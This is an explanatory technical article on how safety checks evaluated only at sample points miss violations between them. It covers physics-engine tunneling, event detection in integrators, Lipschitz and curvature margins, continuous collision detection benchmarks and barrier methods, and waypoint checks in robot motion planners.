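# Safety checks at sample points: what they miss, and how optimizers exploit the gaps

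## What does a check at sample points miss?

A sampled safety check tests a continuous behavior at a finite list of points. The behavior may be a ball's flight in a video game, a robot arm's swing across a workbench, a spacecraft's path past debris, or a neural network's output as its input varies. The checker, which is the program or procedure that decides whether the behavior is safe, cannot test infinitely many instants or inputs, so it evaluates the behavior only at certain times, positions or inputs, called sample points. The spacing between neighboring sample points is the step (h, when it is a length of time). The checker never examines the stretch between them, called the discretization gap. A missed violation occurs when a behavior breaks the safety rule only inside a gap and therefore passes the check.

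A digital sound recording, for example, stores a wave as a list of its heights at regular instants, and the wave's highest point can fall between them. ITU's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), an international standard for audio meters, warns of this problem. According to the Audio Engineering Society, if the same analogue recording is played several times into a meter that reads only the samples, the peak reading changes from one play to the next because the samples land on different parts of the wave. The meter can miss an overload that still distorts the sound at a later stage.

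### The safety margin

Let the safety margin g(t) be a number that is zero or more when the behavior is safe at time t and negative when it is not. For a ball and a wall, g can be the distance between their surfaces, with overlap counting as negative distance. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about signals that vary over time, has nearly the same quantity, called "robustness". In *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), positive robustness implies that a signal satisfies its rule, negative robustness implies that it breaks the rule, and the size measures by how much.

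Whoever defines g decides what g = 0 means physically. In an obstacle-avoidance experiment in *Beyond periodicity* (2026), a paper on optimal control, the safety boundary includes a buffer around each obstacle, so a negative value means the buffer was breached, not necessarily that there was a crash.

The requirement people care about is continuous:

g(t) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T.

The sampled check tests something weaker:

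g(t_k) ≥ 0 for k = 0, 1, …, N,

where t_0, …, t_N are the sample times. Any behavior that meets the continuous requirement passes the sampled check, but the reverse fails, and a good deal of engineering software enforces only the sampled version. Elango, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction*, write that "direct" methods of trajectory planning, which chop the problem into finitely many time points before they optimize, invariably suffer from violations between samples. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) presents a safety controller for robots that move among hidden obstacles. Its proof covers the whole look-ahead interval. The controller that actually runs enforces the constraints at sampled moments, and the paper acknowledges that this does not exclude violations in between.

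One can also write the continuous requirement as a single equation. Elango and colleagues integrate the squared violation over the entire interval and require the result to be zero, which for a continuous g happens only if g never goes negative. This improves on checking a list of points, but a computer still has to evaluate the integral in small steps, so it can still miss a violation between them.

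### A ball and a wall

Suppose a ball of radius r flies at constant speed v straight at a wall of thickness w, and a physics engine tests for overlap once every h seconds. GDQuest's *Tunneling* (2025), a glossary entry for game developers, says engines normally work this way, testing only the object's final position at each update.

The ball overlaps the wall from the moment its front touches the near face until its back leaves the far face. During that time its center travels w + 2r. Between consecutive tests the center travels vh. If vh is smaller than w + 2r, at least one test must fall during the overlap. If vh is larger, the ball can be entirely in front of the wall at one test and entirely behind it at the next, which game developers call tunneling.

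Whether a miss actually happens depends on the phase, that is, on where the tests fall relative to the crossing. The positions of the center at successive tests form a row of marks, vh apart. If the row is equally likely to start anywhere, the chance that some mark lands inside the overlap stretch is (w + 2r)/(vh), and so

chance of a miss = 1 − (w + 2r)/(vh), whenever vh exceeds w + 2r.

A ball of radius 1 cm is thrown at an ordinary speed of 10 m/s towards a wall 2 cm thick, and the program tests for overlap at a common rate of 60 times a second. The ball overlaps the wall for 4 cm of its path but travels 16.7 cm between tests, so the chance that it passes through undetected is 1 − 4/16.7, or about 76%. That chance falls to 52% at 120 tests a second, 4% at 240 and zero at 250. A bullet at 400 m/s travels 6.7 m between tests at the original rate, and would skip a 20 cm brick wall about 97%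 of the time.

The 76% figure covers many throws from varied starting positions. In a deterministic simulator, repeating the same throw always gives the same result. Whoever or whatever chooses the starting position also chooses the phase, and that can be an optimizer, meaning any process that searches for high-scoring solutions. Engines can address this with continuous collision detection, which tests for contact over the whole motion between two updates.

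### Missed events and wrong paths

In the ball example, the engine correctly computes the path as speed multiplied by time. The only failure is that it doesn't run a test at the right moment. Coarse steps can also make the path itself wrong, but this integration error is a separate fault that needs other remedies.

Gravity alone is enough to make a simulated path wrong. A ball dropped from rest falls 4.91 m in one second. Semi-implicit Euler, a simple stepping rule, first updates the ball's velocity, then moves the ball at the new velocity for the whole step. At 60 steps a second, the simulated ball falls 4.99 m, about 8 cm too far. Even if a checker examined every instant of the simulated path without error, its result would apply to the wrong path.

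A more accurate integrator reduces integration error but can still miss an event between sample points. *Reliable event detection for Taylor methods in astrodynamics* (Biscani and Izzo, 2022) explains why. Simulation packages, including SciPy, MATLAB and other common tools, usually detect an event by checking whether some quantity, such as the safety margin g, changes sign from one point to the next. This takes little computation, but if the quantity crosses zero twice within a step, its sign is the same at both ends and the method records nothing. For example, two simulated planets can begin and end a collision within one step without being detected. Tuning the step size carefully makes this less likely but can't rule it out. It also loses much of the benefit of an adaptive integrator, which saves computation by taking long steps where the motion is smooth.

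MathWorks' *Zero-Crossing Detection*, part of the manual for the simulation program Simulink, shows the effect on a bouncing ball. In the last half second of one run the program detected 44 zero crossings at one point in the model. After a tenfold loosening of the error tolerance it detected 24. (A looser tolerance also lets the computed path drift, so some of the lost 20 may be bounces that the new path did not contain.)

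Each of the two errors makes the other worse. MathWorks' *zero crossing detection with fixed step simulation* gives an example with two slightly offset sine waves that both cross zero within one step. When the program locates only the first crossing, everything it later computes from the other wave is less accurate. Avoiding this just by shrinking the step can take a lot of computation. For one model whose output is a voltage, MathWorks' *Use Fixed-Step Zero-Crossing Detection for Faster Simulations* gives 50 billionths of a second as the largest step that still gets accurate results without crossing detection.

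Slow objects can tunnel too. In *Hybrid Simulation Safety* (2017), a simulated ball bounces lower and lower. The detector always overshoots each crossing slightly, and it can register the next one only after the ball rises above a small tolerance. Eventually a bounce is too weak to clear the tolerance, so the detector registers no crossing and the ball sinks through the floor.

### From samples to a guarantee

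Samples alone say nothing about the gap between them. They start to say something once there is a limit on how fast g can change. Suppose g never changes by more than L per second. L is a Lipschitz bound, after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Every moment t lies within h/2 of some sample time t_k, so

g(t) ≥ g(t_k) − Lh/2.

If g is at least Lh/2 at every sample, it is nowhere negative, so passing the finite list of tests guarantees the continuous requirement. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, contrasts this kind of result with statistical guarantees from random samples, which allow a small fraction of violations. The Lipschitz assumption makes it possible to rule out violations entirely.

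The same bound sets a minimum duration for a violation of a given depth. The function g takes at least D/L seconds to fall to a depth D below zero and at least as long to return, so the violation lasts at least 2D/L. The ball overlaps the wall by at most 2 cm, so at 10 m/s the minimum is 4 milliseconds, which is exactly how long the ball takes to cross. A violation deeper than Lh/2 lasts longer than a step, so at least one sample falls within it.

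A checker that uses this margin has to reject a lot of harmless behavior. For the ball, Lh/2 is 8.3 cm, so any throw with a sample closer to the wall than that fails the test, including throws that would have stopped in time. Control engineers face the same problem. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) treats controllers that act only every T seconds and measures how far the safe region must shrink to account for the time between actions. One of its margins grows in proportion to e^(cT) − 1 for a constant c. This is roughly proportional to T for short intervals, just as Lh/2 is proportional to h, but it grows exponentially for long ones.

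A limit on curvature gives a much smaller margin. Suppose the second derivative of g never exceeds M in absolute value. Between two neighboring samples, g can then fall below the straight line joining their values by at most Mh²/8. This worst case occurs at the midpoint, when g curves upward at the full rate M over the whole interval. If g is at least Mh²/8 at both samples, it stays nonnegative between them. Halving the step h divides this margin by four, but divides the Lipschitz margin only by two.

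For a ball in free flight above a floor, g is its height and M is the acceleration of gravity. At 60 tests a second, the curvature bound Mh²/8 is about a third of a millimeter, while the Lipschitz bound is 8.3 cm for a top speed of 10 m/s. But the curvature bound requires a finite M, and none exists for the thin wall. The distance to the wall shrinks at 10 m/s until the ball's center reaches the middle of the wall, then grows at 10 m/s, so its rate of change jumps at that point. Someone who set M to zero because the ball flies at constant speed would certify a ball that had just gone through the wall.

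The curvature formula predicts the violation between sample points well in one spacecraft planning example. Yasintus and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Node Distribution via Probability Density Functions for Birkhoff Pseudospectral Trajectory Optimisation*, simulated a spacecraft that had to stay 300 km away from a piece of debris. (Real keep-out zones are on the order of kilometers; they chose a large one to make the geometry clear.) A standard planner with 50 sample points kept the required distance at every point, but between two of them the path came 49.8 km inside the zone.

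Their analysis treats the relative motion near the closest approach as a straight line at speed v. If the nearest sample point is exactly on the boundary, s seconds from the closest approach, the path intrudes by about v²s²/(2ρ), where ρ is the keep-out radius. This is Mh²/8 again, with M = v²/ρ and h = 2s.

The formula also explains why adding sample points can allow a deeper intrusion. In their results, the intrusion fell to 2.72 km with 80 points, the nearest of which was 3.44 seconds from the closest approach. With 85 points, the nearest was 7.94 seconds away, which implies an intrusion about five times as deep at the same relative speed. Adding points moves all of them, and the depth here depends on how far the nearest one is from the closest approach.

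### Where the bound has to come from

Everything above depends on L or M being correct. Multiplying the steepest slope between neighboring sample points by a safety factor does not guarantee a correct L.

To see why, take any safe g and any finite set of samples, and add a narrow spike down to −1 in a gap between samples. The sampled values don't change, so neither does any estimate that depends only on them. The spike makes the true L much larger, but no measured slope reflects it, so measured slopes can only give a lower bound on L. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point in statistical terms: unless every input has been sampled, one can estimate a lower confidence bound on L but not an upper one.

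A larger safety factor does not fix the method. *On using estimates of Lipschitz constants in global optimization* (Hansen, Jaumard and Lu, 1992) gives a class of one-variable functions for which a search that relies on such an estimate misses the true optimum, however large the multiple. *Global optimization requires global information* (Baritompa and Stephens, 1996) shows that, without outside information, a deterministic search must sample arbitrarily close to every point in the domain to find a function's true maximum or minimum, and a randomized search has an arbitrarily small chance of success on some functions. These limits apply to finding the lowest value of g, which is also a global optimization problem.

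In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that certifies a robot's planned commands using a simulator and a few observations of the real system. The program needs a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two, and it first tests whether the observations contradict the bound it is given. When the team supplied a bound about 32 times too small, the observations were consistent with it and the test passed. With noise-free data, the program then issued a safety certificate for a plan that ran into an obstacle. The test rejected the bound only after the team halved it again, and then in just 9 of 140 conditions. Huang and colleagues write that data can refute a bound of this sort but never confirm it.

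A trustworthy bound comes from knowledge of the system, such as a motor's top speed or equations of motion whose parameters lie in known ranges. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) uses constants of this type to cover the states between samples. Its safety function depends on the system's state, and the paper uses limits on that function's gradient and on how fast the state can change. By the chain rule, the product of these two limits is a valid L. Adding limits on how quickly the gradient and the dynamics vary gives an M.

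Some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant L. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies programs written by language models to predict how a small physical system moves. The acceptance test compares their predictions with sampled runs. If the real and predicted dynamics both obey a Lipschitz bound, an error of a given size at one point implies errors throughout a surrounding region of some minimum volume, so samples have a chance of landing in it. This argument fails at a wall that stops a cart instantly, because the dynamics jump there. A program can be exactly right everywhere except at the wall, and it passes if no sampled run touches the wall. If a random run touches the wall with probability r, N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N.

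### The cost in several dimensions

Time has only one axis, so halving the time step just doubles the number of tests. With several inputs, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A checker that tests 100 values of each input needs 10,000 points for two inputs and ten billion for five. At a thousandth of a second per test, ten billion tests take almost four months, and a sixth input raises that to about 32 years. Halving the spacing in five dimensions multiplies the number of tests by 32.

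The margin also grows with the number of inputs. In a grid with spacing s over d inputs, the middle of a cell lies s√d/2 from the nearest grid point, so the Lipschitz margin rises from Ls/2 for one input to Ls√d/2 for d inputs. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) presents a method meant to use fewer samples, but the number it needs still grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

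Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study how many evaluations it takes to find a function's maximum to within ε and prove that the answer is right, given a known Lipschitz constant L. The worst case is a constant function. One evaluation finds its maximum, but proving it takes on the order of (L/ε)^d evaluations in d dimensions, because a bump of height ε could lie anywhere without a sample point nearby.

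Most functions are kinder than that, and the common way to profit from it is adaptive bisection. For a single time interval it works like this:

1. Evaluate g at the middle of the interval.
2. If g is negative there, report a violation.
3. If g is at least L times half the interval's length, the whole interval is safe, and the checker is done with it.
4. Otherwise cut the interval in two and repeat on each half.

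The number of evaluations the checker needs depends much more on how long an object stays near the limit than on how close it gets. Consider one second of motion at no more than 10 m/s. If the object is 5 m from the wall at the half-second mark, one evaluation is enough. If an idealized ball flies in at 10 m/s, turns back 1 cm short of the wall after half a second and flies out at the same speed, the checker needs three evaluations. The one at the midpoint is inconclusive, but the two at the quarter marks each cover their half with a centimeter to spare. If an object creeps along the wall for the full second with 1 cm of clearance, the checker needs 512 intervals and 1,023 evaluations.

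Biscani and Izzo use a similar procedure to find events that a sign check at the ends of a step misses, such as when g crosses zero twice within the step. Their integrator represents g within each step as a polynomial, accurate to the integrator's tolerance. The program first computes a range that must contain every value of the polynomial during the step. If the range excludes zero, no event occurs. Otherwise, the program applies Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of roots by counting sign changes in the coefficients, and keeps halving the step until each piece contains at most one crossing.

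With d inputs, the intervals become boxes, and splitting a box along every axis produces 2^d smaller ones. Bachoc and colleagues prove that a method of this kind uses close to the fewest evaluations that any certifying method could use on the same function. It needs few evaluations in regions where the function is far from its extreme value, which for a safety check are the regions where g is large. A system that operates close to its limit over a wide range of inputs has few such regions, so the number of evaluations rises back toward that of the full grid.

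## How do physics engines catch collisions between time steps?

A physics engine moves every object forward by one time step, tests for overlaps, corrects the ones it finds and repeats. *Continuous Collision*, a talk for game developers by Erin Catto, covers the ways to handle a collision that falls between two tests. Catto wrote the open-source engine Box2D and worked on the physics of Diablo 3, a game in which bodies and debris fly around at high speed.

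The simplest remedies keep the same collision test. A designer can thicken the floor or cap the speed of objects so that nothing crosses a wall within one step. Dividing each step into substeps also works, but the fastest object then determines how many tests the whole scene needs. The 400 m/s bullet from the previous section would need about 2,000 tests a second, 33 times the usual rate, to be sure of hitting its 20 cm brick wall. Box2D's *Simulation*, a chapter of the engine's manual, recommends four substeps for each 1/60 s step, but these are meant to make joints and contacts more accurate. Box2D has a separate test for tunneling.

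That kind of test checks the path instead of the end position. A ray cast draws a line from the old position to the new one and finds what it hits. Ray casts suit round objects but not long thin ones, so Catto, who used them in Tomb Raider: Legend, had to limit how elongated the game's shapes could be. A linear shape cast sweeps the whole shape along the line, but without rotating it. Unity's *Sweep-based CCD* (continuous collision detection) gives the example of a pinball flipper, which only rotates, so a straight sweep can't detect that it hits the ball.

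### Time of impact

The time of impact is the first moment within a step at which two shapes touch. Conservative advancement, which Brian Mirtich introduced for rigid convex objects in 1996, finds it with rotation included:

1. Measure the distance between the two shapes.
2. Compute a maximum closing speed: the speed at which the centers approach each other, plus, for each shape, its rate of spin times the distance from its center to its farthest point.
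3. Divide the distance by that speed. The shapes cannot touch any sooner, so move both forward by that much time.
4. Repeat until the distance falls below a tolerance, which counts as a collision, or until the step ends.

The maximum closing speed is a Lipschitz bound, as in the previous section, but here it also determines where the next sample goes.

For a ball flying straight at a wall, the bound equals the true closing speed, and a single advance reaches the wall. Spin makes the bound looser. Suppose a thin stick 20 cm long flies at a wall at 10 m/s while spinning at 50 radians per second, or about eight turns per second. At the start of the step it points straight at the wall, with its center 22 cm away and its tip 12 cm away. The bound on its closing speed is 10 + 50 × 0.1 = 15 m/s, so the first safe advance is 0.12/15 s, or 8 milliseconds.

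| Advances so far | Time (ms) | Distance to wall (mm) | Next safe advance (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 47.9 | 3.19 |
| 2 | 11.19 | 23.3 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 12.75 | 12.2 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 13.56 | 6.5 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 14.43 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

The true impact comes at 14.52 ms. With a tolerance of 1 mm, the method reports a collision slightly early, after eight advances. It never overshoots because the tip closes at 10 m/s at the start and 6.7 m/s at impact, always slower than the 15 m/s the method assumes.

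The same caution can make the method very slow. In Catto's worst case, a triangle turns about a corner that hovers just above the ground, and a different corner swings down to hit first. The triangle's distance to the ground stays tiny and constant for most of the motion, but the formula calculates each advance as if that distance were shrinking at the speed of the swinging corner, so each advance is tiny too. Halving the distance doubles the number of advances, which can reach the hundreds.

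Catto replaced it with a method that checks the end of the step first. If a corner has gone through the surface by then, the separation was positive at the start and is negative at the end, so bisection is certain to find a crossing. If no corner is through at the end, the method reports no impact, so it misses a "glancing collision", in which a corner rotates into the surface and out again within one step. This is the same fault that Biscani and Izzo described in event detection. Catto accepted it because players never notice and "we are making games, not space ships."

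After finding the time of impact, the engine has to handle the rest of the time step. It can leave the object at the point of impact until the next step, but the lost time can make the motion visibly hitch. Computing the bounce and simulating the remaining time keeps the motion smooth, but the extra substeps can take a lot of processing.

### Speculative contacts

An engine can also prevent the crossing. It finds surfaces that an object might reach during the next step and limits the object's speed toward them, so the object can reach them but not pass through. With a step of 1/60 s, a ball 10 cm from a wall can approach it at no more than 6 m/s. The engine has to handle the bounce separately, because the limit has already slowed the ball by the time it reaches the wall.

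Unity's *Speculative CCD* describes how the Unity game engine enlarges the box around each object to cover its expected motion, including rotation, and treats everything inside as a possible contact. This takes less computation than a sweep and handles the pinball flipper, but it can also produce ghost collisions. For example, a ball rolling over a floor made of separate blocks may jump because the engine computes the contact with the next block as if it were a ramp.

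Tunneling is also still possible, because the engine sizes the box before it works out the forces for that step. If a spinning stick then knocks the ball out of its box, the ball can pass through a wall just outside, where the engine doesn't test for contact until the next step.

### Which pairs get the test

Time-of-impact tests take a lot of computation, so Diablo 3 ran them only between dynamic objects, which respond to forces, and static ones such as floors and walls. Those collisions matter most because an object that falls through the floor is lost from the game, while debris flying through other debris usually makes no difference. Pairs of moving objects got only the ordinary test at each time step, so they could tunnel through each other if they crossed quickly enough.

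By default, Box2D 3.2 still tests moving objects continuously only against static bodies. A developer can flag a fast object as a "bullet", and the engine then also tests it continuously against moving bodies, except other bullets. The engine skips the test for shapes calculated to be too slow to tunnel, and a setting called the safety factor adjusts that threshold. In Box2D (2024), the announcement of version 3.0, Catto wrote that the new design, which combines speculative contacts and time of impact, "seems to prevent almost all" tunneling through static bodies but is less robust for bullets. The Odin programming language's documentation for the 3D engine Box3D, *package vendor:box3d*, also warns that bullets do not solve continuous collision between moving bodies in general.

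According to Unity's *Optimize Rigidbody component collision detection modes*, every object in Unity 6.6 starts in Discrete mode, which tests for collisions only at the time steps, so a fast object can go through walls as well as other objects. The manual advises developers to change modes if they see tunneling, so those who never see it have no reason to change. It recommends trying speculative contacts first, then sweeps against static geometry, and sweeps between moving objects only as a last resort.

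MuJoCo, a simulator common in robotics research, uses the abbreviation CCD for *convex*, not continuous, collision detection. It builds its list of contacts from the objects' current positions and has no time-of-impact stage. Small time steps make up for some of this. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a physics step of 2 ms for two robot benchmarks that run on MuJoCo. At that step size, the ball from the previous section would have to fly faster than 20 m/s to tunnel through its wall. Robot arms seldom move that fast, but an optimizer that can choose speeds may find speeds that high.

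### Root-finding for moving meshes

Simulations of cloth and soft bodies represent surfaces as meshes of triangles, and every corner, or vertex, can move on its own. The standard approach assumes each vertex travels in a straight line at constant speed during the step. Two triangles can then first touch in only two ways: a vertex hits a face, or an edge hits an edge. Both involve four vertices, which all lie in one plane at the moment of contact.

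For a vertex p and a triangle with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃, the condition is

((v₂ − v₁) × (v₃ − v₁)) · (p − v₁) = 0.

Every difference in this formula is linear in time, so the cross product of two of them is quadratic, and its dot product with the third is cubic. The program solves the cubic for times between the start and end of the step. For each root, it must check whether the vertex is inside the triangle at that moment, since the vertex may have crossed the plane outside the triangle. If all four points stay in one plane for the whole step, every moment is a root, and the equation can't be used to find when they touch.

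In exact arithmetic, this test catches every collision for straight-line motion. On a computer it can miss some, because a standard floating-point number holds only about 16 digits and the roots of a cubic are generally irrational. For example, when a vertex hits the edge that two triangles share, a rounding error in the computed time can place the vertex slightly outside both. The program then detects no collision with either triangle and lets the vertex through a closed surface. A vertex can also just graze a triangle's plane, so that the cubic touches zero without crossing it. A tiny error can then shift the cubic away from zero, leaving no root for the program to find.

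### Do continuous tests miss collisions?

*A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection* (Wang, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens by running existing methods on about 60 million queries. Each query tests whether a vertex and a face, or two edges, collide during a step. Nearly all came from four simulations: two colliding cow heads, a falling chain of rings, a twisting mat and a golf ball hitting a wall. The benchmark also includes about 27,000 difficult cases, many built by hand, such as near misses and points that move within a single plane. The correct answers came from Mathematica's symbolic solver, which takes several seconds per query and so is too slow to use inside a simulator.

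These are the totals for the queries from simulations. A false alarm is a reported collision that did not happen.

| Method | Missed collisions | False alarms | Average time in microseconds (vertex–face / edge–edge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic solver in ordinary floating-point arithmetic | 7,501 | 0 | 7.5 / 0.23 |
| Root parity, in exact arithmetic | 7 | 0 | 1,085 / 1,469 |
| Bernstein sign classification | 27 | 27,608 | 34 / 13 |
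| TightCCD | 0 | 177,915 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| Interval root-finding on the cubic | 0 | 16,799 | 6,192 / 847 |
| Interval root-finding in time and position | 0 | 73 | 116 / 216 |
| Wang and colleagues' new interval method | 0 | 19 | 0.74 / 0.78 |

The ordinary cubic solver, which is popular in simulation codes, missed a collision in about one query in 8,000. This rate understates the problem because many of the queries contain no collision. A tolerance can reduce the misses, but the user has to tune it to the speed and size of the objects. Root parity failed because it determines only whether the number of crossings is odd or even, not because of rounding. If a vertex goes through a triangle and back within one step, the method reports no collision.

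False alarms are less dangerous than misses, but they can also spoil a result, as Zhou and colleagues found when they examined robot benchmarks that run on the physics engine PhysX. In one episode, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. PhysX wrongly detected the can inside the basket's wall and removed the supposed overlap in one step, which launched the can at 22 m/s. The benchmark scored this as the robot's failure.

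The fault was in the discrete overlap test. PhysX 5.3.1 treated triangles in its distance calculation as degenerate if their area was below about 1.7 square centimeters, and small pieces of a thin wall were smaller than that. Zhou and colleagues fed 20 of the false contacts back into the collision code. All 20 recurred with the old threshold, but none did with the much smaller threshold from version 5.4.0. With a smaller threshold, one robot-control model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

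### How interval methods avoid misses

Interval root-finding, which dates from the early 1990s, rules out the times and places where no impact can occur, rather than solving for the moment of impact. Let F(t, u, v) be the vector from a point on the triangle, with coordinates u and v, to the vertex at time t. The two collide if F is zero somewhere in the allowed range. The program computes a box guaranteed to contain every value of F over that range. As in Biscani and Izzo's procedure, it discards any range whose box excludes zero and keeps halving the rest. If a range shrinks below a set tolerance and its box still contains zero, the program reports a collision.

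Rounding cannot cause a missed collision, because the program widens each box by more than the largest possible rounding error. A box that is too large may include zero even when F never reaches zero, so the only errors are false alarms. A smaller tolerance produces fewer false alarms but takes longer.

The older interval method was slow because it subdivides in three dimensions and because multiplying two intervals takes four ordinary multiplications and several comparisons. Wang and colleagues used the fact that F is linear in each of its three variables separately, so its extreme values lie at the eight corners of the range. Their program evaluates those corners in ordinary arithmetic and adds an error margin worked out in advance. This made it roughly 250 times faster than the older method, though still about three times slower than the fastest inaccurate one. In two test simulations,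 the complete run took less time than with the ordinary cubic solver, at about 25 seconds instead of 32 in one and 63 to 68 seconds instead of 102 in the other.

The difficult, hand-picked vertex–face queries still averaged 1.5 milliseconds each, about 2,000 times as long as those from simulations. A cap of a million checks limits how long a query can run. When the program reaches the cap, it returns the earliest time at which it has not ruled out a collision, which is still safe.

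A method that is sound in theory can still miss collisions when implemented. A follow-up benchmark, *Time of Impact Dataset for Continuous Collision Detection* (Belgrod, Wang and colleagues, 2021), tested Additive CCD, a form of conservative advancement for triangle meshes. In theory, Additive CCD always stops short of contact, but its reference implementation missed 2,470 collisions in a cloth scene and 258,080 in a scene with many spheres. Belgrod and colleagues suspect that rounding in the square roots of the distance calculation caused the misses.

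They also examined the broad phase, a preliminary filter that discards pairs of objects too far apart to collide. Six public implementations discarded pairs that did collide, even after the team enlarged every bounding box by 1%. Two of the six store candidate pairs in a fixed-length list and ignore any that don't fit. Later tests can't recover a discarded pair. The team's own method, which runs on graphics processors, missed no collisions. On the scene with the spheres, it took 46 ms per step, compared with 150 ms for Additive CCD and 402 ms for the earlier interval method.

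All these guarantees assume that vertices move in straight lines, but the vertices of a spinning rigid object move along curves. During a step of 1/60 s, the tip of the stick in the earlier example is up to 8.6 mm away from the straight path between its start and end points. (The curvature formula Mh²/8 from the previous section gives 8.7 mm.) Even a perfect test of the straight path would miss a thin obstacle that the tip hits in that gap.

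### Keeping every state free of intersection

Many simulators tolerate an occasional miss because they push overlapping objects apart afterward. Incremental Potential Contact (IPC), which Li and colleagues published in 2020, never allows the overlap. It treats each time step as a minimization problem and adds a barrier, an energy that grows without limit as the distance between two surfaces approaches zero. The solver works toward the answer in small moves. Before each move, a continuous test finds the earliest impact along the proposed path, and the solver stops short of it. Every intermediate state and the path between them are therefore free of intersections, so no object can jump through another.

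The solver also has to leave a gap between surfaces. If it moved them until they touched, the next test would return an impact time of zero and the solver could make no further progress. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues require the surfaces to keep a set fraction of their current distance.

IPC depends completely on the continuous test. Its designers deliberately left the barrier undefined for overlapping surfaces, so the method cannot push them apart again (Kikuchi and Kanai, 2026, *Convex Collision-Free Regions*). According to Belgrod and colleagues, one missed collision can keep the simulation from ever finishing. The test also takes up much of the running time. IPC repeats it for every move of the solver, and the earliest impact anywhere can limit how far the entire mesh moves (Chen, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, *Divide and Truncate*).

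Several newer methods replace the continuous test with a limit on how far each part may move. Offset Geometric Contact (2025) measures the distance from each vertex to the nearest surface it could hit and lets nothing move more than half that far, so two parts can't meet even if they head straight for each other. *Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing* (2026), a survey, describes the method as exceptionally efficient for solvers that update one small part of the mesh at a time. The method needs only a discrete distance measurement and a limit on motion, the same combination that made it possible to guarantee safety from samples in the previous section.

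But the limit applies in every direction, so if two sheets of cloth lie 0.2 mm apart, neither can slide more than 0.1 mm before the next measurement, even though sliding is harmless. Chen and colleagues found that this damps the motion and can lock dense piles of cloth in place. Their alternative puts a plane between each pair of nearby parts and cuts short only motion that would cross it. They used it to simulate 200 layers of cloth, with more than 20 million simultaneous contacts, in under 12.6 ms per step on average. A continuous test before every move was more than ten times slower per move.

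Kikuchi and Kanai similarly confine each vertex to a region bounded by planes. Their program builds the region from surfaces within a search radius, which ideally matches the farthest a vertex can move in one step. In practice, the user picks the radius as a compromise between accuracy and speed. Chen and colleagues avoid relying on that choice by capping every movement at less than half the search radius, so a vertex cannot reach a surface outside that radius.

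For rotating objects, Chen and colleagues combine sampling with an interval test. Their program checks a vertex's curved path at a few points (eight for a step of 1/600 s) to estimate how far the vertex can go before it crosses a plane. It then computes a box that contains the whole arc up to that estimated limit. If the box touches the plane, the program shortens the motion until the box no longer touches it.

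## How do robot planners check the motion between waypoints?

A robot planner usually describes a path as a list of waypoints. For a robot arm, each waypoint is a configuration, meaning one angle for every joint, and the arm moves between waypoints by turning its joints smoothly. A physics engine has to test one motion per time step, but a planner may test thousands of candidate motions before it picks one, so each test has to be fast.

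Many planners are sampling-based. Rapidly exploring random trees (RRT) and probabilistic roadmaps (PRM) pick configurations at random, discard those that are in collision, and join the rest with path segments called edges. According to Merkt, Ivan and Vijayakumar (2019), in *Continuous-Time Collision Avoidance for Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, such planners in practice test some number of configurations along an edge and reject the edge if any of them is in collision. The spacing of these tests is the edge resolution.

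If an arm one meter long turns at the shoulder and the planner tests it every 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, the tip travels 5 cm between tests. A gripper finger 2 cm thick overlaps a rod 1 cm thick for 3 cm of that path, so by the formula for the ball and the wall, the planner misses about 40% of such collisions. A point 10 cm from the shoulder moves only 5 mm between tests, so a resolution that is too coarse for the tip is still finer than necessary near the shoulder.

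Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Feasible Semi-Infinite Program Under Collision Constraints via Subdivision*, measured the effect of edge resolution with a simulated drone in a cage of metal bars. The target was outside the cage, so any path that reached it had to contain a missed collision. They ran RRT-Star, a version of RRT that keeps improving its path, ten times at each of five resolutions. The drone escaped in all ten runs at a spacing of 0.1, seven at 0.05, two at 0.025 and none at 0.0125 or 0.01. At 0.05 and 0.025, the outcome depended on where the random samples fell. Ten runs without an escape are weak evidence of safety, because they are statistically compatible with an escape rate as high as 26%.

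A planner can also choose the spacing between checks based on the robot's shape. Merkt and colleagues describe a roadmap method that keeps joint steps small enough that the space the arm occupies at one configuration overlaps the space it occupies at the next. This can require very small steps, and the 2018 version of the method did not extend to optimizers that adjust several joints at once.

### Optimizers that test only the waypoints

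Trajectory optimizers start with a complete path and adjust it until it is short, smooth and free of collisions. CHOMP, an influential optimizer from 2009, covers the robot with overlapping spheres and uses a precomputed map to look up each sphere's distance to the nearest obstacle. It penalizes spheres that are too close and motion that is jerky, then uses the gradient to reduce the total penalty. The obstacle penalty depends on the robot's position at the waypoints, so an obstacle that fits between two of them may have no effect on the final path.

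One remedy is to add waypoints, but each one adds a full set of joint angles to the problem. For a seven-joint arm, 20 waypoints give 140 unknowns, and 200 waypoints give 1,400.

The other common remedy is a larger safety margin. For example, an arm might have three 40 cm links and joints that turn at up to one radian per second. With the arm stretched out, the first joint can move the tip at 1.2 m/s, the second at 0.8 m/s and the third at 0.4 m/s, so the tip never moves faster than 2.4 m/s. If the waypoints are 0.1 seconds apart, the Lipschitz margin Lh/2 is 12 cm. An arm that has to stay 12 cm away from everything can't reach into a box or pick anything up. Merkt and colleagues point out that the margin also has to grow from link to link along the arm, so it is largest at the hand, where the robot does its work.

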